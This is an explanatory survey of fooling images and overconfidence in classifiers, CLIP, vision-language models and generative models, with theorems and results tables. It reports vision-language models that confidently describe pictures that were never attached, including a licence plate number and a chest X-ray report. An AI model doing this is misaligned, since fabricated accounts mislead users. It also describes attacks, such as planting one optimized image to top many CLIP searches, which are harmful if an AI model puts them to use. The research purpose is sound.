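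A capsule network, designed to preserve positions, never gave any of the fooling images more than 21% confidence. But its average confidence on real digits was only 20%, so the low figures are not evidence that it could distinguish the two. Max pooling can't be the whole explanation either, because ViT-B/16 does not use it and was the easiest network for SPOOF to fool.

Some images that fooled one network also fooled another. Of the five-pixel images that reached at least 90% confidence on the CIFAR-10 version of ResNet-50, 45% also did so on VGG16. Of those that reached that level on VGG16, 9% also did so on ResNet-50.

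### One image for many captions

Image-text models compare images with captions instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels. The best-known, CLIP, was published in 2021. It converts an image and a caption into lists of numbers of the same length, called embeddings. It scores their match by cosine similarity, which is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction and about 0 if they are unrelated. An image search can rank pictures by their similarity to the words a user types.

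Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, looked for a single image that matches many captions at once. For a set of captions c₁ to cₙ, they minimized

L(x) = −min s(x, cₖ)

Here s(x, cₖ) is the similarity between image x and caption cₖ, and the minimum is taken over all captions. Minimizing L raises the lowest similarity, so the search can't succeed by matching the image to only a few captions.

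The first of three search methods started from random pixels and followed the gradient, and its result looks like noise. The second used an evolutionary algorithm to adjust the input of an image generator, which did not require the model's weights. People could not recognize its result either. The third started from an existing picture and limited how much each pixel could change. Its result still resembles the original, so it is closer to an adversarial example than to a fooling image.

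For ten famous paintings, the similarity between each picture and its own title was between 0.27 and 0.33. A single image made by the gradient method scored 0.54 or 0.55 on all ten titles, so a search for any of those titles would rank it above the real painting. Static scored 0.12 to 0.18, so the high scores depend on the optimization, not just on the image being strange.

The ImageNet search targeted 25 class names. The gradient method's image outscored all but one of the 1,250 validation photographs from those classes (99.92%), and the evolutionary image outscored 97.92%. On the 975 class names that the search had not used, the two images outscored 87% and 74% of the photographs on average, respectively. Tests on two newer image-text models, BLIP and SigLIP, also produced images that clearly outscored real photographs on ImageNet.

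The danger of these images is in image search, where images compete to match one caption. One planted picture could come first for many different searches. The fooling images in earlier experiments got confident labels from classifiers, but these might not. If someone used CLIP as a classifier by applying softmax to the ten painting titles, an image with nearly equal scores for all of them would get only about 10% for each.

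Freiberger and colleagues attribute the weakness to the "modality gap", the tendency of CLIP to place images and captions in separate regions of the embedding space. Even a good photograph has a similarity score of only about 0.3 with its caption, so an unnatural image can score much higher. When they shifted the two regions towards each other, the three original fooling images outscored no more than 3.2% of the photographs. But new images made against the adjusted model still outscored between 39% and 63% of the photographs, so the gap explains at most part of the weakness.

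### Chat models with blank, noisy or missing images

A vision-language model takes a picture and a question and answers in words. Unlike an ordinary classifier, it could in principle reply that the picture shows nothing. In tests from 2025 and 2026, however, many of these models often answered as if the picture showed something.

In *Mirage* (2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues gave leading models 200 questions about pictures without attaching the pictures. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models described visual details over 60% of the time without mentioning that the picture was missing or expressing any doubt. Gemini 3 Pro gave the number of a Texas licence plate, and GPT-5 wrote a report on a chest X-ray.

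The wording of the request made a large difference. When the request included a common instruction to base answers on the visual evidence, most models answered confidently 90% to 100% of the time. The models' public chat interfaces flagged the missing picture more often than their programming interfaces, but adding a line that falsely listed one attachment removed that advantage.

Replacing the picture instead of removing it gives a closer comparison with fooling images. *Probing Vision-Language Understanding through the Visual Entailment Task* (2025) replaced every picture in a test with a black one. The model's scores fell only slightly, and it described one of the black pictures as someone washing dishes at a sink.

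*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) tested models on questions about X-rays after replacing each X-ray with the same image of noise or the same photograph of a cat. LLaVA-Med-7B kept all of its correct answers with either image, which means it had not needed the X-rays. Several models that did use the X-rays said "no" whenever they answered a question about whether a finding was present. Gemma-4-26B often declined to answer, 1,599 times for the cat and 840 times for the noise. A vision-only system answered "yes" on 76.6% of the noise displays and 84.0% of the cat displays. This is close to the original problem of a confident label for a meaningless image, and it happened without any optimization.

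How often a model declines depends on the model, the question and the kind of missing evidence:

- Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, blanked the pictures for nine models with openly available weights. The Qwen3-VL models declined to answer 93% to 98% of the time, while Pixtral-12B gave an answer in 72% of cases.
- *OneScene-Bench* (2026) removed the pictures altogether. Qwen3-VL-32B and two other models did not decline any of 1,300 questions. Gemma-4-31B declined all 300 questions of one type and 293 of 300 of another, but only 21 of 700 counting questions.
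- *Seeing without Looking* (2026) added "unknown" as an answer option. With heavy noise, Qwen3-32B chose it for 81% of questions and Gemma-12B for 78%. With no picture at all, neither of them ever chose it.

The results for the Qwen3 models suggest that a visibly spoiled picture can trigger a refusal where a missing one does not. This is a guess, because the studies used different questions and different rules for counting refusals. *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision-Language Control* (2026) found the opposite tendency when it tested the driving decisions of SmolVLM, a small model. Replacing the view of the road with a grey rectangle left the model's decision unchanged on 90% of frames, while removing the picture changed it on 90%. The paper also tested Kimi K3, a much larger model, but its decisions differed in 79% of repeat runs on the same picture, so we can learn very little from its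 responses to blank and noisy frames.

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation based on training. A model learns to predict the right answer from a question and a picture. If the question mostly determines the answer, a model that ignores the picture predicts almost as well as one that uses it. The difference in their average error equals the information the picture adds about the answer once the question is known. The training data also contain no missing or mismatched pictures, so training never rewards the model for declining to answer.

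Researchers tested ten open models on 1,000 questions, each paired with a black image, a wrong image of the same kind and an unrelated image. The models answered as if they had the right evidence in 45% to 88% of cases. After training on such images with "decline" as the correct response, the range fell to 3% to 18%, and the failures on black images disappeared. However, the training also made models sometimes decline when the picture was valid. One model, trained four times, declined on 3.5% to 25% of valid pictures.

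None of these studies tested fooling images in the 2014 sense, because none used a program to search for the picture that would produce the most confident wrong answer. Blank images and static are only the starting points of such a search. A model that declines to describe static might still give a confident answer to an optimized pattern. The leading models in Asadi and colleagues' test also date from 2025, and newer ones have replaced them.

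SPOOF is hard to run on a chat model because it needs a number that rises slightly with each useful change to the image, and a written answer does not provide one. An attacker could use the probability the model assigns to a particular word, but a commercial service may not reveal it.

### Text

Text models can also keep their predictions when the input no longer makes sense to people. Feng and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, used a procedure called input reduction. A program estimates how much each word matters to the prediction, often with gradients, and removes an unimportant one. It repeats this while the prediction stays the same.

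To take an invented example, a model might still label the film review "the plot was dull and the ending made no sense" as negative after it is cut to "the ending made". Feng and colleagues found this behaviour in sentiment analysis, trivia questions and tasks that compare two texts. People were less accurate on the shortened versions, while the models' predictions stayed the same.

Unlike the image attacks, this procedure starts with a real input and only has to preserve a prediction, not raise its confidence. Feng and colleagues attribute the result to the models' overconfidence and their sensitivity to small changes in the input. As a partial remedy, they trained the models further to spread probability as evenly as possible across the answers when given a reduced text.

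## Why are classifiers confident on inputs unlike their training data?

There are two main explanations. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that a classifier's logits keep growing as an input moves away from the training data, so an input far enough away gets a confident label. A later theorem makes this precise for ReLU networks. Nguyen and colleagues instead argue that a discriminative model does not represent how probable an image is, so nothing lowers its confidence when the image is improbable.

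### Logits that grow with distance

Softmax regression, the simplest softmax classifier, has no hidden layers, so each logit is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. Suppose there are only two labels, "lion" and "library", with equal constants, and an image's "lion" logit is 2 higher than its "library" logit. The confidence in "lion" is then 88%. Tripling every pixel value triples the difference to 6 and raises the confidence to 99.8%, although the new image contains no new evidence of a lion.

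Goodfellow and colleagues tested this account by running several digit classifiers on 10,000 noise images, each made of 784 values drawn from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Their main network used maxout units, which output the largest of several weighted sums and are therefore piecewise linear, like ReLU units. They also tested a convolutional maxout network on 1,000 noise images in the format of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. They counted any label with a probability above 50% as an error.

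| Classifier | Training images | Error rate on noise | Average confidence in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxout network with softmax | MNIST | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| Maxout network with a separate yes-or-no output per label | MNIST | 68% | 87.9% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 93.4% | 84.4% |
| Softmax regression | MNIST | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| RBF network | MNIST | 0% | No errors |

The softmax regression result shows that the problem can occur without depth. But the deep network did much worse than the linear one, so depth apparently made it more severe.

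The last row is for a radial basis function (RBF) network, which does not behave linearly. Each of its units responds to how close the input is to a stored point, and the response shrinks towards zero as the distance grows. The network therefore has no strong evidence for any label when the input is far from every stored point. However, RBF units generalize poorly. The network's average confidence on real test digits was only 60.6%, and when the researchers tried deeper networks with similar units, the ones that resisted adversarial changes had high error rates even on their training data.

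The noise in this experiment was further from real images than ordinary static is. The MNIST pixel values in the experiment run from 0 to 1, but about two thirds of the values in a Gaussian sample fall outside that range. In the 784-dimensional space of pixel values, a Gaussian sample is about 28 units from the all-black image, while a typical digit is roughly 9 units away. The experiment is therefore a good test of how classifiers behave far from the data, but it gives weaker evidence about images that a camera could produce.

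### Fooling images in one step

The classifiers usually assigned unmodified noise to only a few classes. Of the maxout network's errors on MNIST, 45.3% were labelled 5 and none were labelled 8. On CIFAR-10, 49.7% of the errors were labelled as frogs, and none as airplanes, automobiles, horses, ships or trucks.

To get a chosen label, Goodfellow and colleagues added one small step in the direction that raises that label's probability:

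x′ = x + ε∇ₓp(y = i | x)

Here x is a fresh noise sample and i is the target label. If the step fails, the program draws a new sample and tries again. On CIFAR-10, one step worked every time for frogs and trucks, although the classifier had not labelled any unmodified sample as a truck. Airplanes were the hardest class, with a success rate of 24.7%, or about four attempts on average. The average success rate over the ten classes was 75.3%.

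Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that evolutionary search was "overkill" for making fooling images, except perhaps on ImageNet. They argued that the regular patterns in the 2014 images came from the search method, and that other kinds of image could fool the networks equally well. Their own test was easier because it had ten labels instead of 1,000 and counted any confidence above 50% as a success. They acknowledged that with more classes, a step towards one label is more likely to raise another label's score by accident.

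Later results support the claim that regular patterns aren't necessary to fool a classifier. SPOOF, the 2025 attack that changes one pixel at a time, has no built-in bias toward patterns and reached median confidences above 96% on three ImageNet networks. But the patterns in the 2014 images did contribute, since removing some of the repeated shapes often lowered the network's confidence. The encoding made those images regular, and the network's training made some of them score higher than others.

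### The theorem for ReLU networks

A ReLU network is piecewise linear, and its behavior far from the training data depends on the last linear piece. In *Exactness at Inference* (2026), for example, small ReLU networks learned f(x) = x² from points between −3 and 3 by approximating the curve with straight segments joined at breakpoints. Training on more points cut the error by almost a factor of ten, mainly by improving the positions of the breakpoints, while their number hardly changed.

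Beyond x = 3 there are no training points to create another breakpoint, so the last segment continues forever. If its slope matches the curve's slope at x = 3, which is 6, the network outputs about 51 at x = 10, where the correct answer is 100. More data between −3 and 3 would not change this.

Each ReLU unit in a network is either on or off for a given image. Images that switch on the same units form a linear region, within which every logit is a fixed weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. A network has a finite number of units and therefore of regions, and the outermost regions extend to infinity.

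Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that for almost any input x, a ReLU network's confidence in some label on αx approaches 100% as the scaling factor α grows. In each region where the network is linear, its logits are f(x) = Vx + a, where V has one row of weights for each label. The proof assumes that no region has two labels with identical rows.

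The proof follows a straight line from the all-zero input through x and beyond:

1. The regions are convex, which means that a straight line that leaves a region can't enter it again. Since there are finitely many regions, the line eventually enters one that it never leaves.
2. In that last region, the logit of label k at the point αx is α(vₖ · x) + aₖ, where vₖ is the label's row of weights.
3. Since the rows differ, one label has the largest value of vₖ · x for almost every x. Its lead over any other label j is α(vₖ − vⱼ) · x + (aₖ − aⱼ). The first part grows in proportion to α, while the second stays the same.
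4. The softmax therefore gives the leading label a share that approaches one.

Suppose a network has ten labels, the input is already in the last region, the constants are equal, and one label's score is 0.5 higher than each of the other nine. The confidence is 1 / (1 + 9e^(−0.5)), or 15.5%, which is close to the 10% of an even split. Multiplying the input by 10 raises the lead to 5 and the confidence to 94.3%. Multiplying it by 20 raises the lead to 10 and the confidence to 99.96%.

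Hein and colleagues say it is hard to imagine a normally trained network violating the condition about identical rows unless its output is constant. They also point out that a common correction for overconfidence, dividing every logit by a constant called the temperature, does not help. A temperature of 10 would bring the lead of 5 back to 0.5, but multiplying the input by another 10 would raise it to 5 again.

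For RBF networks, they proved the opposite. Let r be the distance from an input to the nearest training point, K the number of labels, and γ the rate at which each unit's response falls with squared distance. Let A be a number that measures how much the weights differ between labels. If

r² ≥ (1/γ) · ln[A / ln(1 + Kε)]

then the confidence in every label is within ε of an even split. With K = 10, γ = 1 and A = 100, every input more than about 2.64 units from all the training points gets a confidence between 9% and 11% for each label. Distance from the data is therefore not enough to cause high confidence. What matters is how a network's outputs behave at that distance.

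### How far is far enough?

The theorem does not give the scaling factor, so Hein and colleagues measured it for ordinary networks. They generated uniform random noise with values between 0 and 1, then looked for the smallest multiplier at which the network gave some label 99.9% confidence. The table gives the median multiplier over 10,000 trials. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers, and CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

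| Training images | Median multiplier for 99.9% confidence | Share still above 95% confidence after returning to the valid pixel range |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 98.7% |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 99.8% |

The theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values are limited and most of the scaled inputs exceed the limit. A picture that already has one pixel at full brightness can't be scaled up without exceeding it. The last column shows the results when every value above 1 is lowered to 1. Nearly all of these images still got more than 95% confidence.

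These corrected images look very different from the original noise. A random value between 0 and 1 multiplied by 8.1 exceeds 1 about 88% of the time, so a typical CIFAR-10 image in this test is mostly white with scattered darker values. The last column therefore shows that ordinary networks give confident labels to nearly white images, but it doesn't show that distance from the data is the reason. The corrected images are no longer on the straight line that the proof follows, and they may be in a different linear region.

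Networks can also be highly confident without any scaling of the input, because many pixels can each add a little to one label's lead. In a simple two-class calculation by Kumano and colleagues, a few well-chosen pixels are enough if the weights are large. The theorem covers only extreme distances and does not let anyone choose the label, so producing a confident "lion" still requires a search for a suitable direction.

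### Averaging over uncertain weights

Training normally produces one value for each weight, although many other values would fit the training data almost as well. Classifiers with these other weights would make similar predictions on familiar images but could make very different ones on unfamiliar images. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, argue that ignoring this uncertainty about the weights is the main cause of overconfidence far from the training data.

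They replaced the single set of weights with a Gaussian distribution around it and averaged the predictions. For a classifier with two labels, the averaged prediction is approximately the sigmoid (the two-label version of softmax) of

z = m / √(1 + (π/8)v)

Here m is the ordinary lead of one label over the other, and v is the variance of that lead across plausible weights. If only the last layer's weights are treated as uncertain and an input's features grow by a factor of δ, m grows by a factor of δ and v by a factor of δ². The growth in the numerator and denominator cancels, so z levels off.

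With m = 1 and v = 1, the averaged confidence is about 70%, compared with 73% for the ordinary network. If the features grow tenfold, the ordinary confidence rises to 99.995%, but the averaged confidence rises to about 83% and stays near there however much further the features grow. More uncertainty about the weights lowers this limit.

Kristiadi and colleagues proved that such a ceiling exists for two-label ReLU networks and that uncertainty in the last layer's weights is enough to produce it. With their approximation, the averaging does not move the boundary between the two labels, so it does not reduce accuracy. But it does reduce confidence on familiar images. On a two-class version of MNIST, average confidence on real digits fell from 99.9% to 79.4%.

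They had no proof for more than two labels, so they tested the method on uniform noise multiplied by 2,000. The table gives the average confidence of ordinary networks and of two versions of the method. An even split across the labels would give 10% confidence, or 1% for the CIFAR-100 network.

| Training images | Ordinary network | Uncertainty in the last layer | Uncertainty in all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
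| MNIST | 100.0% | 99.9% | 55.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.7% | 17.4% | 61.8% |
| SVHN | 98.7% | 27.5% | 62.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.5% | 5.9% | 37.1% |

Kristiadi and colleagues write that all the Bayesian methods performed well on this far-away noise, but the last-layer method failed completely on MNIST. The other results may somewhat overstate how well the methods work, because the researchers used uniform noise to set the uncertainty in the weights and then tested on scaled uniform noise. Limiting confidence at extreme distances from the training data also doesn't guarantee low confidence on a fooling image whose pixel values are all in the normal range.

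### Transformers and layer normalization

The theorem for ReLU networks does not directly cover transformers, which are not piecewise linear. Transformers multiply activations together and use layer normalization, which rescales each list of activations to a standard mean and spread. For example, the lists (1, 2, 3) and (10, 20, 30) both become approximately (−1.22, 0, 1.22), so multiplying the activations by 10 does not change what the next layer receives.

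Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, analyzed networks with infinitely wide layers. They proved that for fully connected ReLU networks without layer normalization, some training sets make the output, averaged over random starting weights, grow without limit as inputs move away from the data. With one layer normalization anywhere in the network, this average has a finite bound for every training set. They extended the guarantee to a broader class of architectures that begin with a linear layer followed by layer normalization.

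They also trained small networks on three one-dimensional functions. Beyond the range of the training data, the networks without layer normalization continued the trend from the edge of that range in a straight line, while the outputs of the networks with layer normalization quickly levelled off.

A network with bounded outputs can still be confident. With ten labels, one logit needs a lead of only 11.4 over nine equal rivals for 99.99% confidence, and the proof by Ziomek and colleagues does not show that the bound is below 11.4. The proof also assumes training with squared error instead of the usual softmax loss. Ziomek and colleagues also show that some networks with layer normalization fit their training data as well as possible and still have unbounded outputs, so the guarantee depends on which weights training finds.

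The vision transformer ViT-B/16 is a counterexample to any simple version of the distance account. It uses layer normalization, and it was the easiest of three ImageNet classifiers to fool with static and with SPOOF. All of those attacks used valid pixel values, so unlimited growth of the logits can't fully explain its confidence.

Recent models, especially those without convolutions, are among the best calibrated, according to research that *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) cites. But a network that is well calibrated on ordinary images can still give confident labels to inputs unlike its training data.

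### Unfamiliar inputs often lower confidence

Kang, Setlur and colleagues found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) that a network's predictions often drift towards a constant as inputs become less like the training data, so most unfamiliar images do not push its confidence towards 100%. The constant is close to the best guess the network could make without seeing the input. For a classifier with ten equally common labels, that guess is 10% for each label, which is the output Goodfellow and colleagues wanted for rubbish inputs.

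They tested convolutional image networks and a text transformer on eight datasets, with changes such as added noise, sketches in place of photographs, and reviews from different sources. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a simple model to tell it apart from the training set. The easier the two were to distinguish, the closer the main network's predictions were to the constant.

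Kang and colleagues also looked for the mechanism inside networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Training leaves each layer sensitive mainly to the few directions in which its training inputs vary. An unfamiliar image produces activations that lie partly outside those directions, so the signal weakens from layer to layer. The output then depends mostly on the network's constant terms, which produce something close to the best single guess for all inputs.

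This finding does not contradict the theorem for ReLU networks, which considers inputs of unlimited size. The theoretical part of Kang and colleagues' paper considers only inputs of limited size. Real noise images fall between the two cases. When Hein and colleagues ran ordinary networks on smoothed noise with valid pixel values, the average confidence was lower than on real test images every time, but it was also far above an even split:

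| Training images | Real test images | Smoothed noise | Noise after a search for high confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.1% | 46.3% | 100.0% |
| SVHN | 98.0% | 72.0% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 82.5% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.1% | 61.4% | 100.0% |

The last column gives the result of a gradient search that could change each pixel value by up to 0.3. The changed images still looked nothing like the training images. Kang and colleagues report that adversarial inputs are an exception to their pattern, and fooling images are likely to be one for the same reason. Their pattern is an average, so if only one noise image in a million gets a confident label, averaging over a few thousand images will not reveal it, but a search for high confidence can find it.

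### Would it help to know how probable an image is?

Nguyen and colleagues' leading explanation for their results was that the networks were discriminative models. Such a model only has to draw boundaries between classes, so the region it labels "starfish" can be far larger than the part that photographs of starfish occupy. An image inside that region and far from its boundary can get a confident label without resembling a starfish. A generative model would also estimate p(x), how probable the input itself is, so a system could ignore a confident label when p(x) is low. Nguyen and colleagues could not test this because the generative models of 2014 did not work well on images as large as ImageNet's.

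The RBF results show that being discriminative is not enough to cause the problem. An RBF network trained in the usual way also models only the label given the image, yet its confidence falls to an even split between classes as inputs move far from the training data. The hypothesis explains why a classifier has no separate signal that an image is improbable, but not why its confidence in such images is high.

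The proposed remedy also had problems. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a generative model, on CIFAR-10, which contains photographs of animals and vehicles. They compared the probability density Glow assigned to different kinds of image, measured in bits per dimension, where lower numbers mean higher density.

| Images shown to Glow after training on CIFAR-10 | Bits per dimension |
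|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 training images | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10 test images | 3.464 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 2.389 |
| A uniform grey image | 0.589 |
| Random noise | 15.773 |

A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 photographs assigned a higher likelihood to images of house numbers than to the kind of photograph it was trained on. The difference was about 1.1 bits per value, or about 3,300 bits across the 3,072 values in each image. On average, the density for a house number was therefore higher by a factor of roughly 2 to the power of 3,300. Two other types of generative model, PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder, produced the same ranking, as did averaging five Glow models. The effect did not occur in reverse, since a model trained on house numbers assigned a lower likelihood to CIFAR-10 photographs.

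Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the ranking to contrast. The two collections have similar average pixel values, but the pixel values of the house numbers vary less around that average, so they "sit inside" the range of the photographs. Reducing the contrast of either collection raised its likelihood. Their mathematical argument is an approximation that covers only a simplified type of Glow model and assumes that the two averages are equal.

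A uniform grey image can have a high density without being typical, because the probability of a region depends on its volume as well as its density. In a standard Gaussian distribution with 3,072 dimensions, the density is highest at the centre, where it is about e to the power of 1,536 times that of a typical sample. But almost all samples are about 55 units from the centre, because there is vastly more space at that distance than near the middle. The distribution therefore almost never produces an image like the one at the centre.

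A threshold on p(x) would probably catch fooling images that consist of static, because the noise in the table got a far worse score than any photograph. It might not catch nearly uniform images, such as SPOOF's mostly black ones or the plain green square that a CIFAR-10 classifier labelled as a plane. The 2014 patterns are harder to judge, because they are smooth and regular but can also have strong contrast.

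A generative model used as the classifier can also make mistakes. Goodfellow and colleagues tested one that read digits with an error rate of 0.88%, and it mislabelled 97.5% of the adversarial examples they made from the test digits. Still, Nalisnick and colleagues do not rule out using generative models to spot unfamiliar images. They note that other researchers had succeeded by using a score other than the raw likelihood, or by showing the model unfamiliar images during training.

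## Why do some optimized images look like noise and others like objects?

An optimized image usually looks like noise if the search can change every pixel freely. It looks more like an object if a constraint keeps it similar to photographs. The same classifier can give high scores to both kinds of image, so neither kind alone is enough to show what the classifier has learned.

### A score minus a penalty

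Researchers who use activation maximization to study a network usually search for the image x that maximizes

s(x) − R(x)

Here s(x) is the score of a chosen label or unit, and R(x) is a penalty that grows as the image becomes less like a photograph. The penalty is one kind of natural-image prior, a constraint that keeps an optimized image similar to photographs. The search is gradient ascent, usually starting from random noise, except that each step also subtracts the penalty's gradient to lower the penalty. With step size α, x becomes x + α(∇ₓs − ∇ₓR).

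Erhan, Bengio and colleagues introduced the method and its name in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009). Instead of adding a penalty, they rescaled the image after each step so that its norm (the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values) matched the average for the training images. They trained their networks on handwritten digits or on 12-by-12-pixel patches of natural images. For units in the third layer, the search found patterns such as corners and shapes resembling digits, and nine random starting points mostly led to the same pattern.

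On patches of 20 by 20 pixels, the search no longer converged on a single pattern. Erhan and colleagues suspected that the larger images were too complex for the method. The input of a typical ImageNet network is more than 370 times as large.

When Simonyan and colleagues applied the idea to ImageNet labels in 2013, they used an L2 penalty, R(x) = λ‖x‖², which is a constant λ times the sum of the squared pixel values. For a linear score w·x, the best image under this penalty is x = w/(2λ). A larger λ lowers the contrast, but the image always has the same pattern as the weights, so it looks like static if they do.

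The choice of score also affects the result. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, got better-looking images by maximizing a label's logit than by maximizing its softmax confidence. The usual explanation is that the easiest way to raise confidence is often to lower the other logits, which requires no more evidence for the label itself. Olah et al. note that softmax may also be harder to optimize.

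### Penalties against noise

An unconstrained search usually produces noise and fine patterns that change from one pixel to the next. Olah and colleagues trace part of this to layers that skip positions or pool neighbouring values. Backpropagation through these layers creates checkerboard patterns in the gradient, and the search adds them to the image. They do not claim to understand the noise fully, but they report that a long enough search tends to reveal some of what the unit detects underneath it.

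Total variation is a penalty that adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. The rows 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 and 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 have the same L2 penalty, because each contains four ones. But the sum of squared differences between neighbours is 7 for the first row and 1 for the second, so total variation is lower for the second. For a gradual ramp from 0 to 1 across eight pixels, the sum is only 1/7, so this squared version of the penalty is also lower for blurred edges than for sharp ones.

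Blurring the image during the search has a similar effect. Suppose the program replaces each pixel in a row with half its own value plus a quarter of each neighbour's. One round of this removes stripes that alternate from one pixel to the next, halves the contrast of stripes that repeat every four pixels, and reduces the contrast of stripes that repeat every 32 pixels by about 1%. After ten rounds, the four-pixel stripes keep about 0.1% of their contrast and the 32-pixel stripes about 91%. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) combined several new constraints of this kind because earlier images had been hard to recognize.

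With random shifts, the program moves, rotates or rescales the image slightly before each step, so the search in effect maximizes the average score over many versions of the image. If a fine pattern adds 5 to a logit in one position and subtracts 5 when it moves one pixel to the left, it adds nothing on average, while a dog's ear adds about the same amount in both positions.

Olah and colleagues also changed the coordinates of the search. They described the image as a sum of waves, from coarse to fine, and scaled the waves to match their typical strength in photographs, which is roughly proportional to 1/f, where f is the wave's frequency. If the gradient is equally strong for every wave, a step in the scaled coordinates changes each wave in proportion to 1/f², so a wave with 50 cycles across the image changes 2,500 times less than a wave with one cycle. The best images are the same in either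 set of coordinates, but the search may reach different ones. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether the change only speeds up the search or also works as a prior.

These methods mainly control local structure. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, a 2019 survey, notes that they can produce several pieces of bell pepper scattered across an image instead of one pepper. They would probably also allow the CPPN patterns of 2014, because those were already smooth and regular. The basic procedure still works on newer designs. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) applied it to vision transformers as well as convolutional networks, and also used it to make adversarial examples.

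### Priors learned from photographs

A generator is a network that turns a list of numbers, called a code, into an image. In 2016, Nguyen and four co-authors trained a generator on photographs and used it for activation maximization. They used gradient ascent to adjust the code z, rather than the pixels, to maximize s(G(z)) − R(z), where G(z) is the generated image and R(z) penalizes extreme codes.

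Vitalab's *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2018), a summary of the method, describes how the generator is trained. A fixed network converts a photograph into a list of features, and the generator learns to rebuild the photograph from them. Training pushes the rebuilt image to match the original's pixels and to produce similar features in a comparison network. A discriminator network learns to tell rebuilt images from real ones, and the generator learns to make that harder. The 2019 survey compared seven methods and found that this one gave the most natural colours and overall structure, though it calls this a subjective judgement.

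A later method from 2016, Plug and Play Generative Networks, used a learned prior that provides the gradient of an image's probability. Bayes' rule shows why this is useful:

log p(x | y) = log p(y | x) + log p(x) − log p(y)

By Bayes' rule, log p(x|y) = log p(y|x) + log p(x) − log p(y), and the last term does not depend on the image x. So if s(x) is log p(y|x), the logarithm of the classifier's confidence in label y, and R(x) is −log p(x), then maximizing s(x) − R(x) finds the most probable image with that label. That image can be as plain as a grey square, so these methods also add random noise at each step to produce varied, typical images.

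Classifier guidance applies the same rule to a diffusion model, which makes an image by starting from static and removing the noise in many small steps. At each step, the diffusion model estimates the gradient of log p(x), and a classifier trained on noisy images provides the gradient of log p(y | x). The program follows

∇ₓ log p(x) + w∇ₓ log p(y | x)

With w = 1, this is Bayes' rule, and a larger w gives the classifier more influence. Without the first term, the method is essentially the unconstrained search that produced fooling images in 2014.

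Olah and colleagues warn that learned priors make it harder to tell whether an image's appearance comes from the classifier or the prior. If a classifier responded only to orange on blue, a generator trained on photographs might still produce a complete starfish, because the orange-on-blue objects in its training photographs had arms. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) criticizes both hand-designed and learned priors. It argues that penalties can introduce their own biases, and that methods which describe an image in words and pass the words to a diffusion model lose information.

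### Images from a robust classifier

Removing the learned prior is one way to test what the classifier contributes. In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) made recognizable images by raising the class score of a single classifier, without a generator or a smoothness penalty. Instead, they changed how the classifier was trained.

They used adversarial training, which replaces each training image with the worst input found near it:

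minimize the average of max L(x + δ, y) over small changes δ

L is the classifier's error on the correct label y, and δ is the change made to the image. For ImageNet, the norm of δ could be at most 3. In a linear classifier with two labels, the worst change of size ε reduces the correct label's lead by ε‖w‖, where w holds the weights that determine the lead. Training on these worst changes therefore discourages weights that increase ‖w‖ without adding much to the lead on real photographs. After such training, raising a label's score a lot takes larger changes, and people can usually see what these changes depict.

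To make an image, the researchers drew a random starting point from a Gaussian distribution fitted to photographs of the class, then took 60 gradient steps, staying within a distance of 40 from the starting point. They compared the results with images from BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time.

| ImageNet images | Inception Score (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
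| Real photographs | 331.9 | Not given |
| Robust classifier | 259.0 | 36.0 |
| BigGAN | 233.1 | 7.4 |

The Inception Score is weak evidence here, because it is high whenever another classifier is confident about each image and the images cover many labels. A set of 1,000 fooling images made against that classifier, one for each label and each with nearly 100% confidence, would score nearly 1,000, about three times as much as real photographs. Santurkar and colleagues similarly note that their images are essentially adversarial examples, which often fool other classifiers too. BigGAN did much better on the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of a whole set of images with those of real photographs. A NeurIPS reviewer of *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019) also found a number of the images very noisy and said that some looked like blends of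 several images.

Even so, the images contain recognizable animals and objects, although the optimization started from only blurry mixtures of the colours and layout typical of a class. Most of the detail must have come from the classifier, which labelled only 45% of ImageNet photographs correctly. A classifier's accuracy therefore doesn't determine whether images optimized for it are recognizable.

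Robust training does not guarantee that a classifier learns the object itself. Santurkar and colleagues trained a robust classifier to tell horses from zebras, and it appeared to associate horses with blue sky. When they used it to turn zebras into horses, the resulting images did not show plausible horses, but they did reveal the wrong association.

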